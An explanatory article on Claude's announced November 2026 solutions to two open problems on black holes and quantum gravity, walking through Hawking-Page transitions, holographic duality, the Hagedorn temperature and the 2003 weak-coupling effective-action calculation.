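# Claude's November 2026 results on black holes and quantum gravity

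## What Claude solved, and the physics needed to follow it

On 17 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Both concern black holes and quantum gravity, a theory not yet found that would join Einstein's account of gravity to quantum mechanics. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) gives the full account. The company had mentioned the results briefly eight days earlier on the model's launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A preprint on one of the problems is dated 7 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026), the preprint credits the calculation only to an internal Claude research model, with no version number, while the credit to Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic.

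That preprint is about what happens when a certain kind of imaginary universe heats up. In 1983 Stephen Hawking and Don Page showed that hot gas in such a universe gives way to a black hole once the temperature is high enough, and that the change is sudden, like boiling. Their argument assumes that spacetime has a definite shape. In 2003 Aharony, Marsano and colleagues showed in *The Hagedorn/Deconfinement Phase Transition in Weakly Coupled Large N Gauge Theories* that the sign of a single number determines whether the change is still sudden when spacetime has no definite shape. Nobody finished computing that number for more than twenty years. Claude finished the computation and found that the change is still sudden.

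The other problem concerns the modular bootstrap, a method for ruling out theories of quantum gravity in a spacetime with two dimensions of space and one of time. Physicists impose conditions that any consistent theory must meet and discard the candidates that fail. Researchers had tried for years to determine how much the simplest version of the method can exclude, and Claude found the exact limit.

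Both results concern model spacetimes with a negative cosmological constant. The cosmological constant is a term in Einstein's equations, and in our universe it is positive, which makes the expansion of space speed up. Theorists study the models because they can do calculations there that nobody knows how to do for the real universe. Neither result is a theory of quantum gravity or describes a black hole that an astronomer could observe, as Elia (2026) also points out in *Claude resuelve dos problemas abiertos sobre agujeros negros*.

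### Why gravity and quantum mechanics conflict

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of 1915, gravity is the shape of spacetime. Matter and energy bend spacetime, and falling objects follow the straightest possible paths through it. Einstein's equations determine one definite shape from the matter and a starting state.

In quantum mechanics, however, an electron generally has no exact position, only a range of possible positions, each with a probability. The electron also has mass, so it bends spacetime slightly. If it is in an equal mixture of two places, Einstein's equations require a definite location for that mass, but quantum mechanics does not provide one until somebody measures the electron's position.

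The obvious repair is to treat the shape of spacetime as one more quantum field, as physicists did with electromagnetism, but this works only at energies well below the Planck energy, E_P, which is 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV. Each successive quantum correction to gravity is about (E/E_P)² times the size of the one before, where E is the energy of the process. The Large Hadron Collider collides protons at about 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV, so the factor there is roughly 10⁻³⁰, and the corrections are far too small for any experiment to detect. Near the Planck energy the factor approaches one, and the corrections stop shrinking. They also introduce new infinities, each of which requires a new constant that only an experiment could fix. The theory would need infinitely many of these constants, so it can't make predictions at those energies.

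With no experiments to guide them, theorists look for situations where the two theories already have to meet. Barrau (2020), in *Black Holes and Quantum Gravity*, suggests that black holes may come to serve as a laboratory for new physics, and the reason is mostly thermodynamic. In 1974 Hawking found that a black hole of mass M glows with a temperature

T = ħc³ / (8πGMk).

Here ħ is Planck's constant from quantum mechanics, G is Newton's constant of gravity, c is the speed of light, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the formula gives a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin, far colder than the 2.7 kelvin radiation that fills the sky.

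An object with a temperature and an energy also has an entropy. A black hole's entropy is a quarter of the area of its horizon, the surface from inside which nothing escapes, measured in units of the Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres) squared. For a black hole with the Sun's mass, the entropy is about 10⁷⁷. In ordinary physics, entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. For a gas, these are the different ways of placing and moving its molecules. In general relativity, however, a settled black hole has only a mass, an electric charge and a spin, which leaves nothing to arrange. A theory of quantum gravity has to explain what microscopic arrangements a black hole's entropy counts, and has to give the correct value for that entropy.

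The dependence on area is also odd. If a balloon of gas doubles in radius at fixed temperature and density, its entropy increases eightfold, in proportion to its volume. A black hole's entropy increases only fourfold when its radius doubles, as one would expect for ordinary matter in a space with one fewer dimension.

### Anti-de Sitter space

A black hole in open space never settles into a stable balance with surroundings at a fixed temperature. In the formula above, the temperature falls as the mass rises, so a black hole that absorbs a little energy gets colder and then absorbs more, while one that loses a little gets hotter and radiates faster. To study a stable balance, it helps to put the black hole in a box.

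Anti-de Sitter space, or AdS space, is a spacetime with constant negative curvature that acts like such a box. A two-dimensional analogue is a surface shaped like a saddle at every point. A length called the AdS radius, L, sets the amount of curvature. The boundary is infinitely far from the centre, but a light ray sent from the centre reflects off it and returns in a finite time, πL/c by a clock at the centre. If L is one light-second, the round trip takes 3.14 seconds. A ball thrown from the centre never reaches the boundary. However hard it is thrown, it slows, falls back and passes the centre after the same 3.14 seconds.

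Radiation from a black hole in AdS space therefore comes back. A black hole whose horizon is roughly as large as L, or larger, also gets hotter as it grows, the reverse of what happens in open space. These black holes can stay in equilibrium with their own radiation indefinitely, so it makes sense to ask whether gas or a black hole is the preferred state at a given temperature.

### Holographic duality and conformal field theory

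AdS space is also useful because it has a boundary. In 1997 the physicist Juan Maldacena proposed that a theory of gravity inside AdS space is exactly equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity on that boundary, in one dimension fewer. Physicists call this holographic duality, or AdS/CFT. The two theories have the same states with the same energies, and so the same temperatures and entropies. A black hole in the gravity theory corresponds to a hot cloud of particles in the boundary theory. Nobody has proved the duality in general, but calculations on the two sides have agreed wherever physicists could do both. The duality also makes the area rule for entropy look less strange.

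The boundary theory is a conformal field theory, or CFT, which is a kind of quantum field theory. In a quantum field theory, fields fill space and particles are ripples in them. Most such theories have a preferred size, which in the theory of the strong nuclear force is about the width of a proton, 10⁻¹⁵ metres. A CFT has no preferred size and looks the same at every length scale. Water nearly does too at its critical point, at 374 °C and about 218 atmospheres, where it contains droplets and bubbles of all sizes and a magnified patch resembles the whole.

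For the black hole problem, it matters that a CFT on a sphere of radius R has no other length scale. Its temperature is therefore meaningful only relative to 1/R (in units where ħ, c and k equal one), and doubling the radius while halving the temperature changes nothing of substance.

The CFT in the black hole problem is N=4 super Yang-Mills, a highly symmetric relative of the theory of the strong force. It has four spacetime dimensions and is dual to string theory in a spacetime with five AdS dimensions and five more that form a small sphere. The modular bootstrap deals with CFTs in two spacetime dimensions, whose duals are theories of gravity in three.

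### What large N means

Quarks, the constituents of protons, carry one of three kinds of charge, called colours. Gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, convert one colour into another, so the gluon field is a 3 × 3 matrix, or grid of numbers, with eight independent gluons. N=4 super Yang-Mills has the same structure, but with N colours and N² − 1 gluons, or 9,999 gluons when N = 100. (The N in the theory's name is a different quantity, the number of supersymmetries.) Many calculations become simpler as N grows without limit, much as a gas of 10²³ molecules is simpler to describe than a gas of ten.

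On the gravity side, N sets the strength of gravity. In the five-dimensional case Newton's constant is G = πL³/(2N²), so a large N means weak gravity and small quantum fluctuations in the spacetime. G also determines a black hole's entropy, which is the horizon's area divided by 4G. In five dimensions the horizon is a three-dimensional surface. A horizon of radius L has area 2π²L³, so the black hole's entropy is πN², or about 31,000 for N = 100. The entropy of a gas of particles in the same space does not grow with N.

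The boundary theory has the same two regimes. On a sphere, the lines of force that leave a gluon can end only on other gluons, so only combinations whose colours cancel can exist. Working at weak coupling, Aharony and colleagues showed that at low temperature these colourless combinations form a thin gas, whose free energy (energy minus temperature times entropy) is of order one. At high temperature the restriction hardly matters, and the gluons form a plasma with a free energy of order N². *Hedgehog black holes and the Polyakov loop at strong coupling* (2007) describes the same change in free energy at strong coupling, where the dual spacetime is smooth and the high-temperature state is a large black hole. A free energy of order N² in the boundary theory therefore indicates a black hole in the dual spacetime.

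### The partition function and the order of a transition

Both of Claude's problems are about a quantity that physicists call the partition function. It is a sum over all the states of a system in which each state counts less the more energy it has:

Z(T) = sum of e^(−E/T) over all states.

Each term divided by Z is the probability of finding the system in that state at temperature T. Energy, entropy and free energy follow from Z; the free energy is −T ln Z. Dual theories have the same states and energies, so they have the same partition function.

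A made-up example shows how the sum can produce a sudden change. Suppose a system has one state with energy zero and e^(N²) states with energy N². Then

Z = 1 + e^(N²) × e^(−N²/T) = 1 + e^(N²(1 − 1/T)).

The low state is favoured by its low energy and the high states by their number, and the two terms are equal at T = 1. With N = 10 the change is gradual. At a temperature one per cent below the crossing, the second term is 0.36 and the system spends about 27 per cent of its time in the high states. One per cent above the crossing, the term is 2.7 and the share is 73 per cent. With N = 100 the second term rises from about 10⁻⁴⁴ to about 10⁴³ over the same range, so the system switches almost completely from the low state to the high states. The switch is perfectly sharp only for infinite N, which is why Aharony and colleagues note that the transition in the gauge theory is smoothed out at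 any finite N.

The real gauge theory also has states in between, and their number determines whether the transition is abrupt or smooth. If the example also had states at energy N²/2, each would have weight e^(−N²/2) at T = 1. With e^(0.4N²) of them, their combined weight would be e^(−0.1N²), which for N = 10 is about 0.00005, compared with 1 for the low state and 1 for the high states combined. The system would almost never be at the halfway energy, so its energy would jump as the temperature rose. With e^(0.6N²) of them, the combined weight for N = 10 would be about 22,000, and the system would most likely be at the halfway energy. If states were similarly numerous at all the other intermediate energies, the system's energy would rise smoothly with temperature.

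A jump like this is called a first-order transition. Elia uses boiling, a familiar example, to explain the Hawking-Page result. At sea level, water at 100 °C has a density of about 958 kilograms per cubic metre and the steam above it about 0.6, and no density in between is stable. Turning one kilogram of water into steam takes about 2,260 kilojoules, and the temperature stays constant throughout. In a continuous transition, the system's properties change direction at the transition temperature but do not skip any values.

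The same substance can have both sudden and continuous transitions. At about 100 atmospheres, water boils at roughly 311 °C, and the densities of the liquid and steam are 689 and 55 kilograms per cubic metre. At the critical point, the two densities become equal and the transition is continuous. At higher pressures, water changes from liquid-like to steam-like with no transition. So a transition that is sudden under one set of conditions may not be sudden under others. For the Hawking-Page transition, the condition to vary is the strength of the interactions, and the outcome was far from obvious. The 1998 paper *Large N Strong/Weak Coupling Phase Transition and the Correspondence Principle* argued that the transition disappears once the interactions are weak enough.

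### Strong coupling, weak coupling and geometry

Two gluons interact with a strength that physicists write as g². A gluon can also split in two and re-form by way of N different colours, each of which contributes g², so the total is proportional to g²N. This product, called the 't Hooft coupling or λ, is a better measure than g² of how strongly the whole theory interacts. With N = 100, λ is 0.1 when g² = 0.001, but it reaches 10 when g² is still only 0.1.

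When λ is small, physicists calculate by adding up corrections in powers of λ. At λ = 0.1, ignoring numerical factors, each correction is about a tenth of the one before, so a few terms are enough. At λ = 10, the corrections grow, so the method doesn't work.

The coupling also has a meaning in the dual spacetime. The basic objects there are strings, with a typical length ℓ, and the AdS radius compares with that length as

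L/ℓ = λ^(1/4).

For λ = 100 million, space curves on a scale of 100 string lengths. Strings are small enough on that scale to be treated as points, so Einstein's equations hold to good accuracy. Excited strings also have little effect at the temperatures where black holes form. *A Pendant for Polya*, a paper on the thermodynamics of the gauge theory, puts the Hawking-Page transition at T = 3/(2π), or about 0.48 in units of 1/L. The temperature at which strings multiply without limit grows as λ^(1/4). The standard flat-space formula puts it at about 1.1 for λ = 10,000 and about 11 for λ = 100 million, far above the transition.

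As λ falls, the strings grow relative to the radius of curvature. They are as long as the radius at λ = 1 and ten times longer at λ = 0.0001. A distance has a meaning only if there is something smaller to measure it with, and strings ten times the size of the space they live in are too large to measure it. At this point the formula for L/ℓ is better read as a sign that Einstein's picture has failed, and with it any definite geometry. In the limit of no coupling at all, *The Hagedorn Transition, Deconfinement and N=4 SYM Theory*, a 1999 paper, describes the dual as a string theory "with vanishing tension", in which stretching a string takes no energy.

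This is why the question about the Hawking-Page transition had to be studied in the boundary theory. Reed (2026) writes in *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two black-hole problems* that the calculation on the gravity side becomes impossible where spacetime loses its definite shape, while the quantum side remains calculable in principle. The gauge theory is easiest to handle at weak coupling.

How far the high-temperature state at weak coupling can be called a black hole is partly a matter of judgement. The 1999 paper's comparison with Hawking and Page assumes that the duality still holds at small or zero coupling. *Hawking-Page transition on a spin chain* (2024) treats the identification of the two transitions as a strong-coupling effect, but also holds that the simpler model at zero coupling captures the passage from thermal AdS space to a black hole. *N=4 SYM on S^3 with Near Critical Chemical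 Potentials* (2008) goes further, suggesting that the weakly coupled theory might offer a way to study black holes in string theory. If the duality holds at every coupling, as most physicists who work on it expect, then the weakly coupled plasma is the same object as the large black hole, but at a coupling where nobody knows how to describe its horizon. At couplings around one, neither the expansion in λ nor Einstein's equations can be trusted, so Elia is right that agreement at weak and strong coupling does not establish that the transition keeps the same character in between.

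## How the black hole question was posed, 1983 to 1999

Hawking and Page did their calculation in four spacetime dimensions, but the dual of N=4 super Yang-Mills has five AdS dimensions. In *Anti-de Sitter Space, Thermal Phase Transition, And Confinement In Gauge Theories* (1998), Edward Witten extended the calculation to any number of dimensions and explained what the transition means for the gauge theory. The gravity formulas below are his, for five dimensions and in units where ħ, c and k equal one.

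### A black hole's temperature in AdS space

Suppose a black hole in five-dimensional AdS space has its horizon at radius r₊. The rate at which clocks run at radius r depends on the function

f(r) = 1 + r²/L² − m/r²,

where m is proportional to the black hole's mass. At the horizon f is zero, which gives m = r₊² + r₊⁴/L². In AdS space with no black hole, m is zero and f never falls below one.

Physicists find the temperature by treating time as an imaginary number. Over a time t, a state of energy E picks up a factor of e^(−iEt). The partition function weights the same state by e^(−E/T), which equals e^(−iEt) when t = −i/T, an imaginary time of length 1/T. The partition function also requires each state to return to where it started, so imaginary time must form a circle of circumference 1/T.

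Near the horizon this circle shrinks to a point, like the circles drawn around the centre of a disc. On a flat disc each circle's circumference is 2π times its radius. With any other ratio the centre would be the tip of a cone, and Einstein's equations fail at such a tip. Only one circumference avoids it, so a black hole of a given size has only one possible temperature. It equals the slope of f at the horizon divided by 4π:

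T = r₊/(πL²) + 1/(2πr₊).

The second term dominates for a small black hole, so the temperature falls as the hole grows, as it does in open space, while the first term dominates for a large one, so the temperature rises. The two effects balance at r₊ = L/√2, where the temperature reaches its minimum of √2/(πL), about 0.450/L.

Below that temperature no black hole can be in equilibrium, and AdS space contains only hot gas. Above it two sizes of black hole share each temperature:

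r₊ = (L/2) × (πLT ± √((πLT)² − 2)).

At T = 0.5/L, for example, the radii are 0.444L and 1.127L. The smaller hole is unstable, like a black hole in open space, and the larger one is stable.

### When the black hole takes over

At a fixed temperature, the preferred state is the one with the lowest free energy. A stable black hole can have a higher free energy than the gas, so the two have to be compared.

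In Einstein's theory the free energy comes from a quantity called the action, and here the action is proportional to the volume of the whole spacetime, including the circle of imaginary time. Both volumes are infinite, but their difference is not. Witten cuts both spacetimes off at the same large radius, subtracts one volume from the other, and then moves the cut-off to infinity. Two effects survive:

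- The black hole's spacetime stops at the horizon, so it lacks a volume proportional to r₊⁴.
- The two time circles must have the same length at the cut-off. Clocks run at slightly different rates in the two spacetimes, so this condition gives the black hole's spacetime an extra volume proportional to (r₊²L² + r₊⁴)/2.

The net difference is proportional to (r₊²L² − r₊⁴)/2. With the constants restored, and Newton's constant written in terms of N, the black hole's free energy is

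F = (N²/4L) × (r₊²/L² − r₊⁴/L⁴).

This free energy is measured relative to empty AdS space. The gas has a free energy of order one, which is negligible compared with N². The formula is positive for r₊ below L and negative above it, so the transition occurs at r₊ = L. Putting that radius into the temperature formula gives a transition temperature of 1/(πL) + 1/(2πL) = 3/(2πL), or about 0.477/L. The table shows both black holes through the transition.

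| Temperature (in 1/L) | Small hole: radius (in L) | Small hole: free energy (in N²/L) | Large hole: radius (in L) | Large hole: free energy (in N²/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.440 | none | none | none | none |
| 0.450 | 0.707 | 0.063 | 0.707 | 0.063 |
| 0.460 | 0.574 | 0.055 | 0.871 | 0.046 |
| 0.477 | 0.500 | 0.047 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.040 | 1.127 | −0.086 |
| 0.600 | 0.319 | 0.023 | 1.566 | −0.889 |

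At temperatures between 0.450/L and 0.477/L, a large black hole can exist, but the gas has the lower free energy. Just above 0.477/L, the black hole has the lower free energy, and any remaining gas is like water that has been heated past its boiling point but has not yet boiled.

The transition is first order because the two free energies have different slopes where they cross. Entropy is minus the slope of the free energy against temperature, so it jumps from order one for the gas to πN² for the black hole. The energy jumps too. A black hole of radius r₊ has energy (3N²/4L) × (r₊²/L² + r₊⁴/L⁴). At the crossing, where r₊ = L, this is 3N²/(2L), or 15,000/L for N = 100. It equals the temperature times the jump in entropy, as a latent heat should.

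A free-energy barrier separates the gas from the large black hole, which distinguishes the Hawking-Page transition from a continuous one. The small black hole lies between the two states, and at the transition temperature it has radius L/2 and a free energy of 0.047N²/L. Dividing by the temperature gives 0.098N², so the small hole's weight relative to either stable state is e^(−0.098N²), or about 0.00005 for N = 10 and about 10⁻⁴²⁶ for N = 100.

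### What the transition means in the gauge theory

Holographic duality gives a recipe for the gauge theory's partition function at strong coupling. The gauge theory is on a three-sphere, with imaginary time as a circle. One considers every five-dimensional spacetime that has this sphere and circle as its boundary, and adds up their contributions. AdS space with hot gas has that boundary, and so does AdS space with a black hole. Witten concluded that the switch from one to the other must also be a transition in N=4 super Yang-Mills, at the same temperature. (In these units the three-sphere has radius R = L.)

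He then checked that it is a deconfinement transition. One sign is the jump in free energy from order one to order N². Another is the Polyakov loop, u₁, which equals e^(−F_q/T), where F_q is the free energy added by one extra, very heavy quark. In a confined phase the quark's line of force has nowhere to end, so F_q is infinite and u₁ is zero. In a plasma F_q is finite, so u₁ is not zero.

In the dual spacetime, the line of force is a string that hangs from the boundary into the interior. As the quark goes once round the circle of imaginary time, the string sweeps out a surface whose only edge is that circle. If there is a black hole, the circle shrinks to a point at the horizon, so it is the edge of a disc that the string can sweep out. With only gas, the circle never shrinks to a point and is not the edge of any disc, just as a rubber band around an endless pipe is not the edge of any disc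 on the pipe's surface. The string then has no allowed surface, and u₁ is zero. Both signs of deconfinement therefore appear at the Hawking-Page temperature.

On a sphere, a lone quark's line of force has nowhere to end, so the average of u₁ is exactly zero at any temperature, even in the plasma. Witten traced this to an angle in the string theory. Each value of the angle gives a nonzero u₁ with a different phase, and these values average to zero. Aharony and colleagues avoid the problem by using the size of u₁ and ignoring its phase. From here on, u₁ means this size.

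The word "confinement" also complicates the picture. Quarks in a proton are confined because the strong force between them does not fade with distance. Witten points out that the low-temperature phase on a sphere needs no such force, since it follows from the rule that colours must cancel in a closed space. N=4 super Yang-Mills has no confined phase in infinite flat space at any temperature above zero, because in a conformal theory, making the sphere infinitely large has the same effect as making it infinitely hot.

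The hot limit also allows a numerical comparison of the black hole with a plasma of free particles. At high temperature r₊ is close to πL²T, and the black hole's free energy approaches −(π⁴/4)N²L³T⁴. The free energy of the theory without interactions, on a sphere of the same size, approaches −(π⁴/3)N²L³T⁴, so the black hole's value is exactly three quarters of the free one. Aharony and colleagues report that physicists generally assume the ratio changes smoothly from one to three quarters as the coupling grows. The known correction at weak coupling, a factor of 1 − 3λ/(2π²), does at least lower the ratio. This comparison applies only at very high temperatures and doesn't show what happens near the transition.

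### Counting the states of the free theory

A year after Witten's paper, Bo Sundborg studied the opposite extreme, zero coupling, in *The Hagedorn Transition, Deconfinement and N=4 SYM Theory*. He kept the rule that colours must cancel, because it holds at any coupling above zero, however small. Without interactions, the thermodynamics becomes a counting problem.

On a sphere each field can vibrate only in certain modes, each with a definite energy. In units of 1/R, the lowest modes of N=4 super Yang-Mills are six of energy 1 from its scalar fields (fields with no direction attached), sixteen of energy 3/2 from its fermions, and six of energy 2 from its gluons. Higher modes add whole units of energy. The single-particle partition function adds up all of them, leaving out the choice of colours. With x = e^(−1/T), it begins

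z(x) = 6x + 16x^(3/2) + 30x² + …

The 30 consists of the six gluon modes and 24 higher scalar modes. Aharony and colleagues give the whole sum in closed form:

z(x) = (6x + 16x^(3/2) + 12x² − 2x³)/(1 − x)³.

Every particle in the theory carries colour as an N × N matrix. Multiplying several matrices and taking the trace, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal, cancels the colours. Moving the last matrix to the front leaves the trace unchanged, so Sundborg compares the resulting states to necklaces, in which the particles are beads and only their order around the loop matters.

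Aharony and colleagues use a simpler case to show why this leads to a limiting temperature. Suppose there are only two kinds of bead, A and B, each with energy 1. A string of E beads can have 2^E different orders, and joining its ends into a loop divides the number by roughly E. For E = 3 there are four necklaces (AAA, AAB, ABB and BBB), for E = 10 there are 108, and for E = 20 there are 52,488. The partition function weights each by e^(−E/T), so all the necklaces of energy E together contribute about

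(2e^(−1/T))^E / E.

At T = 1.3 the quantity in brackets, 2e^(−1/T), is 0.93, and long necklaces hardly matter. Those with 100 beads contribute 0.000005. At T = 1.6 the quantity is 1.07, so necklaces with 100 beads contribute about 9, those with 1,000 beads contribute about 4 × 10²⁶, and the sum is infinite. The border between the two cases is the Hagedorn temperature of the example, where 2e^(−1/T) = 1, or T = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44.

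In the real theory, z(x) replaces 2e^(−1/T). Necklaces of k beads contribute about z^k/k, and the sum over all k is −ln(1 − z), which becomes infinite when z reaches one. Since a state can contain any number of necklaces, the full partition function grows roughly as 1/(1 − z). The Hagedorn temperature is therefore the temperature at which z(x) = 1.

The equation looks unpleasant but can be solved by hand. Budzik and Sharma (2026), in *Thermal Giant Graviton Expansion*, use t = √x as their variable, and in their form the condition reduces to

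(6t² − 2t³)/(1 − t)³ = 1.

Multiplying out gives t³ − 3t² − 3t + 1 = 0, which factorises as (t + 1)(t² − 4t + 1) = 0. The only solution between zero and one is t = 2 − √3, or about 0.268. Squaring it gives x = 7 − 4√3, about 0.0718, and since 1/x = 7 + 4√3, the temperature is

T_H = 1/ln(7 + 4√3) ≈ 0.380

in units of 1/R. As a check, at this temperature the scalars contribute 0.577 to z, the fermions 0.385 and the gluons 0.038, which add up to one. Sundborg's own value was x ≈ 0.072. One coefficient in his gluon count differs from the later papers (6 in place of 2), but the correction changes x by only about one part in ten thousand.

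Gluons contribute only a small share of z in N=4 super Yang-Mills, so the temperature at which z reaches one depends strongly on the theory. Without scalars and fermions, the temperature must rise until the gluon modes alone bring z to one. Aharony and colleagues find that this happens at 0.759/R, exactly twice the N=4 value.

### Beyond the Hagedorn temperature

An infinite partition function would mean that the system can never get hotter than T_H. With infinitely many colours that would be true, but for any finite N the count above eventually includes the same state more than once. For 2 × 2 matrices, for instance, the trace of M³ is not independent of the shorter traces:

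tr M³ = ½ × (3 × tr M × tr M² − (tr M)³).

If M has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, both sides equal 9. Larger matrices obey similar identities for longer products. At energies of order N² these identities stop the exponential growth, and the system can be heated past T_H into a plasma with a free energy of order N².

So the free theory also has a deconfinement transition, exactly at the Hagedorn temperature. That contradicted the 1998 argument that the transition disappears at weak coupling. Sundborg suggested that the results disagreed because the earlier work had included the corrections that strings make to Einstein's equations, but not the effect of the many string states on the thermodynamics.

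The two transition temperatures, 0.380/R with no coupling and 0.477/R at strong coupling, differ by only about a quarter. At strong coupling, the Hagedorn temperature is far above the transition temperature. In *Hagedorn temperature from holography*, Bigazzi, Canneti and colleagues (2026) report that string theory and an independent gauge-theory method agree on the first four terms of its expansion at strong coupling. At zero coupling, Budzik and Sharma have recovered the value 1/ln(7 + 4√3) from a string description of a closely related theory with the same partition function. Theorists can therefore calculate the Hagedorn temperature well at both zero and strong coupling, but knowing it does not settle the order of the transition.

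### Why the free theory cannot decide

Writing the free theory's partition function in terms of u₁ helps show what is missing. Averaging over all rotations of the colours enforces the colour rule. Each rotation is an N × N matrix, but only its N eigenvalues matter here, and they are points on a circle of radius one. The quantity u₁ is the distance from the circle's centre to the average position of these points. It is zero if the points are evenly spread around the circle and one if they all coincide.

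The averaging itself acts like a repulsion between the points, while the thermal particles act like an attraction that gets stronger with temperature. Near the transition the combined effect is a weight e^(−S) for each value of u₁, with

S = N²(1 − z)u₁².

The 1 comes from the repulsion and the z from the attraction. The formula holds up to u₁ = 1/2, where the density of points falls to zero on one side of the circle. Beyond that, a gap opens and a more complicated formula applies.

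For N = 100 and a temperature one per cent below the Hagedorn temperature T_H, 1 − z is 0.039, and S rises from zero at u₁ = 0 to about 97 at u₁ = 1/2. The system is therefore about 10⁴² times less likely to be at u₁ = 1/2 than at u₁ = 0. One per cent above T_H, 1 − z is −0.040 and S falls to −100 at u₁ = 1/2, so the system moves to u₁ = 1/2 and a little beyond. Exactly at T_H, 1 − z is zero and S is zero for every u₁ from 0 to 1/2, so the potential is flat and all these values are equally likely.

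Along the flat stretch, the system's energy rises from zero to 3N²/(8R). Over this whole range, the number of states grows with energy as e^(E/T_H), which exactly cancels the factor e^(−E/T_H) in the partition function. The free gauge theory corresponds to the case in the earlier made-up example with e^(0.5N²) states at the halfway energy. This case is the borderline between a sudden transition and a continuous one.

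| | No coupling | Strong coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Transition temperature | 0.380/R | 0.477/R |
| Jump in energy | 0.375N²/R | 1.5N²/R |
| Jump in entropy | 0.988N² | 3.14N² |
| Barrier between the phases (free energy divided by T) | none | 0.098N² |

Both Sundborg and Aharony et al. call the free transition first order, which is correct by the usual definition because u₁ jumps from 0 to 1/2 and the energy also jumps. But an ordinary first-order transition has a barrier like the small black hole, and this one has none. Its partition function also grows without limit as the temperature approaches T_H from below, which is more typical of a continuous transition.

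A small change to a flat potential can have a large effect. Suppose weak interactions raise the middle of the flat stretch above its two ends by only 0.001N². For N = 100 that is a difference of 10 in S, which makes the middle about 22,000 times less likely than either end. For N = 1,000 the difference is 1,000, and the system has to jump from one end to the other. If the interactions lower the middle by the same amount, the system settles there and u₁ grows smoothly with temperature. When N is large enough, even the weakest coupling determines which of these happens, but the free theory can't show which way the potential will bend. In 2003 Aharony and colleagues reduced that question to the sign of one coefficient, and Claude found that the coefficient has the sign that produces a barrier.

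## The calculation set up in 2003 and why it stayed unfinished

To find out which way interactions bend the flat potential, physicists have to derive it again with the coupling switched on. Aharony and colleagues set up a way to do this at weak coupling for gauge theories whose particles all carry colour as N × N matrices. These include N=4 super Yang-Mills and its simplest relative, pure Yang-Mills theory, which contains only gluons.

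### Reducing the theory to one matrix

The method starts by putting the theory on a sphere of radius R, where almost every mode has an energy of about 1/R or more. At weak coupling these modes barely affect one another, so physicists can calculate their effects as a series in powers of λ.

One mode is an exception. The gluon field has a component along the time direction, and the part of it that is constant over the sphere, an N × N matrix called α, takes no energy to excite. Nothing keeps α near zero, so its fluctuations are large even when λ is tiny, and an expansion in λ fails for it.

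Aharony and colleagues therefore split the calculation in two. They first hold α fixed and sum over all possible values of every other field, which physicists call integrating out those fields. This leaves a weight e^(−S) for each value of α, where S is the effective action. Then they sum over α. The effective action depends on α only through the matrix U = e^(iα/T), so a problem about infinitely many vibrations reduces to a problem about one matrix. U is the total rotation of a particle's colours when the particle goes once round the circle of imaginary time, and its eigenvalues are the N points on a circle that appeared in the free theory.

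### The terms that can appear

The effective action depends on how the N points are arranged, and a series of averages describes the arrangement. The first, u₁, is the average position of the points. The second, u₂, is the average after doubling each point's angle, so it is large when the points gather in two clusters on opposite sides of the circle. In general, u_n = tr(Uⁿ)/N.

Symmetry rules out most combinations of these averages. Rotating all the points by the same angle θ cannot change S, but it multiplies u₁ by e^(iθ) and u₂ by e^(2iθ). Every allowed term must therefore combine the averages and their complex conjugates so that the angles cancel. For example, u₁ can appear multiplied by its conjugate but not alone.

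The powers of λ follow from Feynman diagrams. In these diagrams lines stand for particles, and the points where lines meet stand for interactions. At large N each extra closed loop brings one more factor of λ and allows one more factor of the averages. The terms that matter here are these:

| Order in λ | Loops in the diagrams | Terms | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | u₁² and u₂² | the free theory |
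| λ | two | u₁²u₂ | links u₁ to u₂ |
| λ² | three | u₁⁴ | bends the potential directly |

There are also order-λ corrections to the u₁² term, which move the Hagedorn temperature a little but do not bend the potential.

With real values for both averages, the effective action near the transition is

S = N²(m²u₁² + m₂²u₂² + 2λI u₁²u₂ + λ²A u₁⁴).

The numbers I and A come from the two-loop and three-loop diagrams. In the free theory m² is the 1 − z of the previous section, so it vanishes at the Hagedorn temperature. There m₂² is still about 0.487 in N=4 super Yang-Mills. This keeps u₂ close to zero unless u₁ pushes it away. For a given u₁, the value of u₂ that makes S smallest is −λI u₁²/m₂². Putting that back into S leaves

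S = N²(m²u₁² + b u₁⁴), with b = λ²(A − I²/m₂²).

The part of b that comes from u₂ is always negative because I is squared, and it favours a sudden transition. The three-loop number A can have either sign, so the outcome depends mainly on A.

### A worked example

The formula for S holds only for u₁ up to 1/2, as in the free theory. To leading order, the density of points at angle θ is (1 + 2u₁ cos θ)/2π, which would be negative at θ = 180° if u₁ were larger than 1/2. S rises again beyond that value.

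Near the Hagedorn temperature T_H, m² is approximately K(T_H − T), where K is about 10.4R for N=4 super Yang-Mills. When m² = 0.01, the temperature is therefore about 0.25 per cent below T_H.

If b = −0.04, the action at u₁ = 0 is zero at every temperature. At u₁ = 1/2 it is N²(m²/4 − 0.0025), which is positive when m² is above 0.01 and negative when m² is below it. When m² falls to 0.01, the system jumps from u₁ = 0 to u₁ = 1/2. A barrier between the two peaks at u₁ = 0.354, where the action is 0.000625N². For N = 100, the peak is about 500 times less likely than either end, and for N = 1,000 the factor is around 10²⁷¹. The barrier has the same role as the small black hole at strong coupling.

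If b = +0.04, both terms in S are positive or zero as long as m² is positive, so u₁ = 0 is the preferred state. Once m² becomes negative, the minimum moves continuously away from zero, with u₁² = −m²/(2b) = −m²/0.08. This gives u₁ = 0.25 at m² = −0.005 and u₁ = 0.5 at m² = −0.02.

| m² | Temperature | Preferred u₁ for b = −0.04 | Preferred u₁ for b = +0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.51% below T_H | 0 | 0 |
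| 0.01 | 0.25% below T_H | jumps from 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | T_H | 0.5 or more | 0 |
| −0.005 | 0.13% above T_H | 0.5 or more | 0.25 |
| −0.01 | 0.25% above T_H | 0.5 or more | 0.354 |
| −0.02 | 0.51% above T_H | 0.5 or more | 0.5 |

When b is positive, there are two continuous transitions. At the first, u₁ starts to grow. At the second, u₁ reaches 1/2 and the gap opens, a change so gentle that physicists call it third order.

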